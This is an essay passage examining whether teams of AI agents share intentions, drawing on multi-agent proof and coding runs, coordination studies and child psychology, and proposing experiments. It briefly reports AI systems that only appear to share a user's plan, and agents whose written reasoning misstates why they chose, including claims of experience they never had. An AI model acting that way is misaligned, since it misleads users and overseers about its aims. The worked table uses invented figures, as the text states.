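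Tenants who book a washing machine through a shared calendar also avoid clashes, without caring whether their neighbours get their laundry done. They differ from the parents in how they respond to a wrong entry. A parent who notices that the other has entered a shift on the wrong day will mention it, because otherwise nobody may collect the child. A tenant has no such reason to correct a neighbour's booking on a day when the tenant doesn't need the machine.

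For a team working on a proof, the corresponding evidence would be agents repairing parts of the graph that their own tasks don't depend on. An experimenter could plant a false statement in a distant branch, give no instruction to review it, and let an agent come across it while searching for something else. An agent that uses the graph only to get its own lemma accepted can ignore the mistake. If the agent reports it, the experimenter should repeat the run after telling the agent that nobody needs the main theorem any more. An agent that generally reports errors it finds would still report this one, but an agent that did so for the sake of the joint proof would no longer have that reason.

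### What the agents repaired

During the work on Huang's theorem, one agent's proof relied on a lemma that a second agent then showed to be false. The first agent proposed a new version that included the missing boundary condition, and this version completed the branch. But the first agent needed the lemma for its own proof, and a disproof is an ordinary contribution on Prove2Me, so both agents could have acted this way without caring about the joint result.

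The Fermat team offers better evidence. Its members wrote the statements in the graph themselves, and other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, one of these checks exposed a false statement at 10:10 a.m. The agents corrected it, and by 12:54 p.m. they had proved the whole branch it belonged to.

On the last day, an agent reported that a lemma it had approved as a reviewer was false. A colleague had computed a case that the reviewer had only argued for, and found a counterexample. The reviewer wrote that the error "was caught before anyone wrote a proof against it". That evening, another objection led an agent to recheck a lemma it had passed. It found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, and at the end of its reasoning it decided to post a correction promptly. Such a correction mainly helps agents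 that would otherwise have built on the lemma.

The agents also revised their plans in response to one another, which in Bratman's terms is responsiveness in intention. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route to a result after another showed that the route rested on a false claim, though it noted that the result might still be true. On the tenth day, an agent took over a problem that another agent had labelled "weeks" of work and solved it in two hours and 16 minutes, because a proof it had written earlier contained the hard part. The graph made these exchanges easier by giving the agents precise statements to discuss, but it did not produce the objections or the changes of plan.

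These examples have two weaknesses as evidence. Some of the agents were acting as reviewers, and a reviewer that finds an error and admits its own mistakes may only be doing its job. Claude also chose most of the excerpts Anthropic published, favoring important or striking moments, so they don't show how often an agent noticed a flaw and left it alone.

The finished proof also contains a lot of duplication. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Claude attributes this to agents proving each theorem in isolation. We would expect such duplication from agents that ignored one another's work, but it is only weak evidence against intended mesh, because a repeated lemma wastes space without making any proof fail. The team's goal was a complete proof, and tidying the files would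 have delayed it.

So it may be a mistake to give one answer for the whole team. An agent that takes an open lemma and returns a proof doesn't need any intention about the rest of the work, because the graph ensures that its proof fits. But the graph doesn't determine which statements to write, so an agent that writes them has to think about what other agents can prove and what they will need. The comparison with the parents' calendar is more apt for that agent.

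### A thousand agents and a database

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. A team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours. It used roughly two billion output tokens, about a third as many as the September team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

The agents started with more material this time. They received fixed statements of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, the definitions these needed, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the September proof. The model was also newer. The faster result therefore doesn't show that a database is better than a theorem graph.

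Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with a shell, a file editor, Lean and its own Git branch. It submitted its proofs to the shared main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents coordinated through a Postgres database, which they used to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Such a database can process a claim as a single transaction, so that if two agents try to take the same task at once, only one succeeds. Agents could check the log to see which results they could now build on. The team kept its plans in the Git repository beside the proofs, so a change of plan could reach everyone without a separate message to each agent.

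One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was instructed to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. Bratman's theory is about small groups in which no one has authority over the others, but this team had 1,000 agents and a lead who assigned the work. A helper that proves its assigned part and returns it is more like an orchestra player following a conductor than one of two friends singing a duet.

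Still, the November run weakens the idea that agents with a purpose-built record don't need to coordinate themselves. Apart from the two roles, the agents received no guidance on how to organise themselves. A database can hold useless notes as well as useful ones, and it contains a theorem graph only if somebody builds one. To keep track of the project, the agents had to record their work in a form that others could use, as parents do when they start a calendar. The 60 fixed statements supplied part of the mesh in advance, but the agents had to decide who would do what between milestones.

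### Other agents as tools and as peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers an explanation of why the theorem graph worked so well. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined result. They have more trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

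An open lemma fits the first kind of request almost perfectly. An agent takes the statement and returns a proof, and Lean checks whether the proof is acceptable. The graph may therefore have succeeded partly because most agents didn't have to deal with one another as peers. Butterfill's Ayesha and Ahmed, who exploit each other's tilting of the table, could also work together on these terms.

Two experiments from the same study illustrate the difference. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and were told to review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

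The team found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.2. But about half of the team's findings came from outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been instructed to look. Within the core code, the team found about 4.9 per million, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The team's members built tools for themselves and specialised in different kinds of flaws, but none of them depended on another's success. If one agent missed a flaw, the others' findings were still valid, so the agents had little need to mesh their plans.

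In the other experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The parts of a game depend on each other, and no fixed statements said how they should connect. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' proposed changes reached the main version, and how much the agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share *s* of a file, others wrote 1 − *s*, and the agent's code-sharing score averages this over its files, giving more weight to files in which *s* is larger:

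sharing = Σ s(1 − s) / Σ s.

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09) / 1.0 = 0.18, while one that never touches a shared file scores zero.

Agents using the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and many were abandoned. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion of their changes while also working on the same files fairly often.

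These teams had a shared repository and a forum, so a shared record doesn't by itself make plans mesh. The Fermat teams' record was different because its statements fixed how the pieces had to connect. Without such statements, the agents either clashed or kept out of each other's way, and we can't tell from a high merge rate which of the successful teams were cooperating. The sharing score can also mislead, since an agent that replaces half of a colleague's file raises it too. The quality of the games doesn't help, because all of them were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players.

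### 1,024 agents without a leader

Agents can also build large programs together without a leader. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The agents chose their own tasks and used lock files to show which ones they had taken. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of arrangement to 1,024 agents whose prompts differed only in an identifying number.

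The agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch. They could run the original and read its documentation, but they could not look at its code or use the internet. On the five hardest programs in the ProgramBench benchmark, the average share of hidden tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol.

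These runs varied the number of agents but not how they coordinated, so they can't show how much of the gain came from coordination and how much came from a thousand agents doing far more work in six hours than one does. The agents' behaviour is more informative here than their scores.

The agents shared a Git repository, a message system and a board for short notes. On the board, they posted claims to areas of work, facts they had confirmed and approaches that had failed. When two agents building FFmpeg, a video tool, found that their claims overlapped, one changed its scope and took on complementary work. This is a clear case of one agent revising its plan in light of another's, but the prompt told agents to announce their claims and to settle collisions by direct message. The harness reminded agents to share useful findings if they finished a turn without posting any. It also started the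 agents one at a time, 30 seconds apart for the first hour and three seconds apart after that, so that fewer of them would try to claim the same work at once.

The prompt instructed each agent to merge its own work ("each step is finished by the person doing it") and to use the coordination tools only when their information could greatly affect others. It did not instruct the agents to review one another's code. Yet in a team of 32 rebuilding the programming language PHP, several agents approved a colleague's contribution before another found a counterexample. The approval was withdrawn, the author fixed the problem, the others reviewed the new version, and one of them merged it. The reviewers spent time on code they could have left to its author.

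Their behaviour is close to the unprompted repair that would favour the comparison with a shared calendar. But the models may have learned code review as a habit from human software projects, where it is routine. Zhan and colleagues also describe selected episodes without saying how common they were, so we can't tell whether most agents in a large team did anything similar.

A change of procedure in the pandoc team is harder to explain as a habit. Two agents agreed that the contributor would update and test a contribution, then pass it to a partner to check and merge. Other agents adopted the arrangement. After some failures, agents noticed that this way of combining their work was failing and changed it, though no entry in the record required them to. Under the new procedure, the partner would update, test, check and merge the contribution. The partners explicitly accepted the extra work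 and did it.

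## Observable evidence that would separate shared intention from its rivals

The agents rebuilding pandoc took on extra work so that their colleagues' contributions would fit, as we would expect if they shared an intention. But behaviour in a log is good evidence of a shared intention only if it would be much less likely without one, and at least four other explanations could account for a well-coordinated run. To tell these explanations apart from shared intention, an experimenter has to change the run in a way that would affect the agents differently under each one.

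### Four rival explanations

The two agents on the Jinja2 task could produce a merged function in which both `case_sensitive` and `reverse` work even if each cared only about its own option and predicted what the other would do. Such agents would still try to avoid merge conflicts, but neither would have a reason to act on a mistake that harms only its partner's option. An agent that intends the joint result should repair or report that mistake.

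The agents may instead be copies of one model that make similar choices. If both tend to add new options at the end of a list and set them to False, their work will often fit together even though neither has considered the other. To test for this, the experimenter can have one agent announce a workable plan that the model would rarely choose. The other agent will adapt to that plan if it is responding to its partner, but if their work fits only because they are alike, it will carry on as though its partner had chosen the usual plan.

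The harness may be coordinating the agents, for example by locking a file while one of them edits it. To test this, the experimenter can switch off the lock and tell both agents it is off. Agents that intend their plans to mesh should find a substitute, such as announcing each edit in a message. If only the lock prevented conflicting edits, conflicts will start to occur and neither agent will try to prevent them. Self-interested agents might also replace the lock, so this test can rule out the harness as the explanation but not self-interest.

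Finally, the agents may talk like a team without that talk guiding what they do. *Acting with AI* describes a similar pattern between people and AI systems, which it calls a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. The system adjusts to feedback, breaks the user's goal into steps and keeps track of the conversation, so the user believes they have a shared plan, but its actions may not match the user's goals. With two agents, an experimenter can restart a run just before they divide the work and have one of them propose the opposite division. If the agreement guides the agents, they will swap edits, but if it is only talk, each will accept the new division and then make the same edits as before. An agent may fail to act even on an accurate belief about its partner, as in the belief-action gap that Goel and colleagues measured.

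### Copies that agree without trying

Two people who will win a prize if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often succeed, because numbers such as 1, 50 and 100 stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the version of the instructions, participants had to pick any answer, guess what another participant would pick, or try to choose the same answer as the other participant.

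The agreement score is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Suppose seven of ten participants choose one of four answers and the other three choose another. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 + 3 = 24 agree, so the score is 4 × 24/45, or about 2.1. Random choice would score about 1, and complete agreement would score 4.

Models agreed with each other more than people did when they only had to pick an answer. This advantage shrank when the instructions asked them to guess or coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups did. The main comparison used older open-weight models, so the gaps may be different for newer ones.

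Agreement in the "pick" version can't come from an attempt to match, because the instructions didn't include matching as a goal. A researcher who sees two copies of a model make compatible choices should therefore first measure how often they do so when neither has information about the other. ParallACT's unaware agents provide such a baseline for code. Copies can also fail because they are alike, since some tasks require team members to do different things.

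### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task of this kind. Each agent in a group proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Ten agents that always guess the same whole number will struggle to make their guesses add up to a target. If each guesses 50 and the total of 500 is too high, they all lower their guesses, probably by too much, and then all raise them again. Their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 437. To reach it, some agents have to change their guesses more than others do.

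Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, the agents had personas and an added instruction to consider what the others might do and what effect their own choices could have on the group.

Riedl wanted to know whether the groups showed synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. For example, a staircase light might have a switch at each end and be on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match. If both positions are equally likely, you can't learn anything about the light from one switch, but you can tell from both whether it is on. Two copies of the same newspaper provide redundant information instead, because you can learn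 everything from either one.

One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses predict it:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive when the group's error carries more information about the future than the separate guesses do in total. If several agents' guesses carry the same information, the formula subtracts it once for each of them, which lowers S.

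After correcting for bias, Riedl found positive synergy in all three conditions. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from combining results from many groups. Groups that had only the rules showed synergy but did not settle into stable coordination.

The instruction to think about the others changed how the groups behaved. Riedl measured how well the guesses of any three agents jointly predicted the group's next error. Their joint predictive power was about zero with the rules alone or with personas, but clearly positive with the added instruction. Agents also took on more distinct and stable roles. However, a third agent's guess added almost nothing to the prediction from the two most informative guesses, so the change came mainly from pairs of agents aligning with the group's feedback.

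Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl takes this to mean that groups need both a common direction and complementary contributions. Evidence that the instruction improved success by increasing synergy was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop oscillating.

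The result also bears on the harness explanation, because the experimenter changed the groups' coordination by adding one instruction to the prompt while keeping the task and feedback the same. If a team coordinates better after such a change, its members may have formed a joint aim, or they may be following a useful rule for adjusting their guesses.

### What a score for the whole group leaves out

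Riedl's measures use only the agents' guesses. If ten simple programs replayed the recorded guesses of a well-coordinated group, they would get the same synergy score without intending anything about one another. The score therefore can't show that each agent plans to succeed partly through the others' intentions, as interlocking requires. Riedl also notes that synergy arises in simple learning systems and in the spread of contagion, and does not imply sophisticated cognition.

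We can't separate shared intention from its rivals by measuring whether the group acts like a single rational agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The paper deliberately leaves out whether the members have any representation of one another, which it notes most philosophical accounts require.

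One example is a learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic adjusts its ratings to make them more accurate. Neither part pursues the real reward, but the system as a whole behaves as if it did. Bratman's theory requires each party to intend the joint activity, so the actor and critic would fail its first condition for shared intention even though they would pass a test for collective agency.

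Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe how researchers now measure synergy more generally. They divide the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

For the staircase light, the one bit of information is entirely synergistic (1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1). If X₁ and X₂ are perfect copies of Y, and Y is equally likely to take either of two values, the one bit is entirely redundant (1 = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0). Clones can supply only redundant information, so synergy would rule out the simplest version of the explanation that the agents choose alike because they are copies of the same model. But a lack of synergy would not rule out shared intention, because two agents may agree to do exactly the same thing.

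The decomposition is difficult to apply. Ordinary measurements give three equations for the four unknown parts, so researchers have to define one part independently, and some of the principles behind the competing definitions are incompatible. The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources, so studies of ten agents have to combine results from pairs or triples, or use a summary measure. The theory doesn't specify what to count as a part of the system, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking whether a result holds under different choices.

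One of Riedl and Rosas's examples shows that synergy doesn't require mutual responsiveness. In a study of people working with an AI system, some people gave correct answers that neither they nor the system had found alone. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy but conclude that only the person was adapting to the partner. Bratman's condition requires both parties to adapt, so a researcher has to change each party's behaviour separately and see whether the other responds.

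### How psychologists test children who cannot explain their intentions

Developmental psychologists already intervene in this way, because a child under two can't report an intention to play together. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello tested 32 children aged 18 or 24 months in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006). An adult started games with each child and interrupted each game for 15 seconds, looking at the child but not responding. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to resume, while none of three young chimpanzees did.

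The children might have wanted the adult back only as a tool. In one game, one player had to lift a cylinder so that the other could take out a toy, so a child who wanted only the toy would still have needed the adult.

To rule out this explanation, Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, tested 24 children aged 27 months in four games. Two games needed a partner, as the cylinder did. In the other two, the players made a toy rabbit pop up or rolled a train down a ramp together, although either player could have done it alone.

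The adult also stopped for different reasons. In the train game, she sometimes knocked her train to the floor by accident and said "Oh, whoops!", and sometimes put it there on purpose and said "Well, no". She then did nothing for ten seconds. Each child saw the accidental version in two games and the deliberate version in the other two.

When the adult was unable to continue, children encouraged her in 33% of interruptions by pointing to her toy or handing it to her. They did so in 19% of interruptions when she was unwilling. They encouraged her almost equally often in games that required a partner (25%) and games that did not (27%). In a second experiment, 24 children aged 21 months encouraged her in 32% of interruptions when she was unable to continue and 17% when she was unwilling, and whether the game required a partner again made little difference.

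These results fit a joint aim better than they fit the tool explanation. A child who wanted only to roll a train had no need to return the adult's train. The child may have wanted company because playing alone was less fun, but Bratman allows that as one reason two people's intentions may depend on each other.

The evidence has limits. The younger children's result relies on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. Each experiment had 24 children, so it could have missed a moderate effect of needing the partner. Most interruptions led to no encouragement, so a single failure to encourage a partner is weak evidence that a child lacked a joint aim.

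Later work has complicated the contrast with apes. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025) used a garden hose to play tug-of-war with 23 bonobos and chimpanzees. When the human let go, more than 60% of the adult apes signalled to the human on their first trial. But tug-of-war needs two players, so the apes may have valued the human only as a means to their own fun. The researchers also planned versions in which the human was clumsy or a third person caused the interruption, but they couldn't run them consistently enough to use the results.

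Another useful control is to repeat the interruption without a joint activity. In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, a puppet stopped while it and a child were walking to fetch some containers. The child waited or helped in 67% of cases when the two had agreed to play together, compared with 20% when the child had been playing individually. A habit of helping anyone who stops can't by itself explain this difference.

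Some failures to distinguish between cases may provide little evidence about joint aims. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in how 60 three-year-olds reacted to a partner who left for a moral reason and one who left for a selfish reason. Children may be committed to a joint game before they understand which reasons justify ending it. An agent team could also have a joint aim without reacting to every distinction philosophers find important.

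### Experiments for agent teams

Experimenters can adapt the interruption test to coding agents. A language model may have been trained on descriptions of these studies, and writing "Let me know if I can help" uses almost no resources. An action that uses up part of a limited budget without improving the agent's own score is therefore better evidence of shared intention than an offer of help.

One test withdraws the partner, which reports either that its testing tool has broken or that it has decided to abandon `reverse`. The first agent needs the partner's code for its own option in only half the runs. An agent with a joint aim should sometimes run the tests for a partner that can't, even when it doesn't need the partner's code. If its intention also depends on the partner's, it should stop combining the options once the partner has clearly given up. An agent that treats the partner as a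 tool should help only when it needs the code. It should also help an unwilling partner less often than an unable one if it expects the help to be wasted, so that difference isn't enough by itself to show a joint aim.

The experimenter tells one agent about a solo shortcut that would save it 30 of its 100 actions. In one version, the shortcut completes the agent's own option but prevents `reverse` from working. An agent that intends the joint result has reason to refuse it. In another version, the shortcut makes both options work but discards the partner's code. This version tests interlocking, because the shortcut achieves the joint result while bypassing the partner. The agent need not refuse, since a large saving can be a good reason to reconsider a plan, but it should consult its partner before discarding the partner's work. The experimenter can vary the saving to see how strongly the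 agent holds to the joint plan.

An experimenter can replace one partner with a script by recording its messages in a successful run and replaying them at the same times in a new run, whatever the other agent does. If the merged code is just as good, success didn't depend on the partner's ability to respond. Success with a script, as with the single-salad partners in the kitchen of Biswas and colleagues, shows at most that one side adjusts.

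The agent's behavior is more informative when the script stops making sense, for example by accepting a proposal that the agent never made. An agent that relies on its partner's plan should notice and try to clear up the misunderstanding. If the run goes smoothly and the agent notices nothing, that is weak evidence against a shared intention, because people can also mistake a script for a partner. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment in which ten people played a hunting game on a small grid with a scripted hunter. The scripted hunter moved immediately after each person did, which gave them the impression that it was responding to them.

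An experimenter can change the partner's plan in ways that sometimes affect the agent's own option, sometimes only the partner's option, and sometimes neither. An example with invented figures shows that this experiment can address all four rival explanations at once.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose the prompt tells both agents to produce a function with both options, but also tells each that evaluators will judge it only on its own option. The agents agree that the first agent will write the line that lists the function's parameters. The experimenter saves the run at this point and restarts it 100 times for each of four messages:

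1. The partner will convert all city names to capitals before grouping them. This breaks `case_sensitive` unless the first agent changes its code.
2. The partner wants `reverse` to follow a library-wide setting when the user leaves it out. This works only if the first agent changes a default value in the parameter line, which makes no difference to `case_sensitive`.
3. The partner has renamed a variable in its own test file, which affects neither option.
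4. An agent from an unrelated project asks for an equally small change that would help only that project.

The experimenter also runs a comparison agent, which is the same model instructed to care only about its own option. All the numbers below are invented, and each is a percentage of 100 runs.

| Message | Comparison agent replies | Comparison agent changes its code | Tested agent replies | Tested agent changes its code |
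|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the agent's own option | 96 | 88 | 97 | 90 |
| Affects only the partner's option | 93 | 15 | 96 | 70 |
| Affects neither option | 90 | 9 | 94 | 11 |
| Request from an unrelated project | 91 | 13 | 95 | 17 |

The replies are almost useless as evidence because both agents answer nearly every message politely. Changes to the agent's own option don't distinguish the two agents either, since both have reason to protect it. The row where only the partner's option is at stake does distinguish them, because there the tested agent changes its code in 70% of runs and the comparison agent in 15%. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44 to 66.

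A purely self-interested agent would behave like the comparison agent. Similarity between copies can't explain the result, because the experimenter chose the partner's new plan. The harness is the same in every row, so it can't explain the differences between rows unless it handles the messages differently. The tested agent changes its code when the partner's plan requires it, so it is doing more than talking about the plan.

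The request from an unrelated project tests another possible explanation for the agent's help, that the model does whatever anyone asks. If the agent had granted 65% of those requests, its help for the partner would be weak evidence of a joint aim. It granted only 17%, so the help seems specific to the partner or to their joint work. The agent's aim may still come from the prompt, but people can also adopt aims that others assign to them.

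These results would support the claims that the agent intends the partner's option to work and revises its plan accordingly. To find out whether the responsiveness is mutual, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with the agents' roles reversed. Testing persistence would require a withdrawal experiment.

Even a team that passed all these tests might lack intentions in Bratman's sense. In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow describes hypothetical creatures that have beliefs and desires but can't make plans. Each one's strongest desire is that the two of them do something together, respond to each other, and do nothing incompatible with what the other most wants. They could help each other and bargain much as Bratman's planners do. Asarnow argues that they can genuinely act together, although they can't plan a party together.

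An experimenter can distinguish a plan from a current desire by adding a delay and a temptation. The partner announces its new plan early, but the first agent can't edit the parameter line until 50 steps later. Meanwhile, the first agent learns of a neater design that would make the partner's plan impossible. An agent with an intention should rule out that design without weighing the question again. However, the harness may show the agent the original message at every step, so the agent could form the same preference afresh each time. The experimenter can shorten the history the agent sees and check whether it has recorded the commitment in its own notes.

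### Written reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show aims that their edits don't. For example, an agent that avoids editing a line because "my partner needs it for `reverse`" seems to have a different aim from one that avoids it because "editing it could cause a conflict". Unlike a message, the reasoning may not be addressed to the partner, so it needn't be an attempt to appear cooperative.

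A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. When Aharon and colleagues let GPT-oss-120B reason more, it often wrote longer and more elaborate arguments and then chose an answer by its position, such as the first in a randomly ordered list. More reasoning did not reliably improve coordination, and sometimes made it worse. A researcher who read only the argument might have thought the model was working out what its partner would choose.

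Riedl's agents sometimes justified a guess with experience they never had. One wrote "In my experience (whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers)" before recommending a starting point near the middle. Its persona may still have influenced the guess, since groups with personas took on more distinct roles. So an agent's written reasoning can indicate what influenced its choice even when it misdescribes how.

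An agent's written reasoning is most useful for suggesting what to change in an experiment. If an agent writes that it is leaving a line alone for its partner's sake, the experimenter can rerun the step with the partner's need removed. If the agent then edits the line, its stated reason becomes more credible. If it still leaves the line alone, the reason probably didn't matter. The experimenter can also delete or alter the written reasoning before the agent acts, to see whether the action depends on it. Aharon and colleagues excluded models available only through an online interface from their main analysis because some commercial models don't reveal their full reasoning.

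A model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it processes text, might show what its written reasoning leaves out. According to Riedl and Rosas, research on how models track beliefs found that models normally represent each character's beliefs separately and use dedicated components to combine them only when one character's beliefs depend on another's. An experimenter could look for similar components in a coding agent and check whether they become active when the agent's partner changes its plan.

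That would be evidence that the agent tracks its partner, but a self-interested agent that predicts its partner would do so too. To support shared intention, researchers would need to find a representation of the joint result that influences both the agent's own work and its help for the partner. If suppressing that representation stopped the agent from helping but left it able to write code and predict its partner accurately, the representation would probably be part of a joint aim.

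Suppressing components can also damage abilities unrelated to cooperation. Riedl and Rosas report that disabling the components that combine information most synergistically harms models' performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. An agent that stops cooperating after such damage may simply no longer be able to follow the task. The experimenter should therefore check that it can still do an equally difficult task without a partner.
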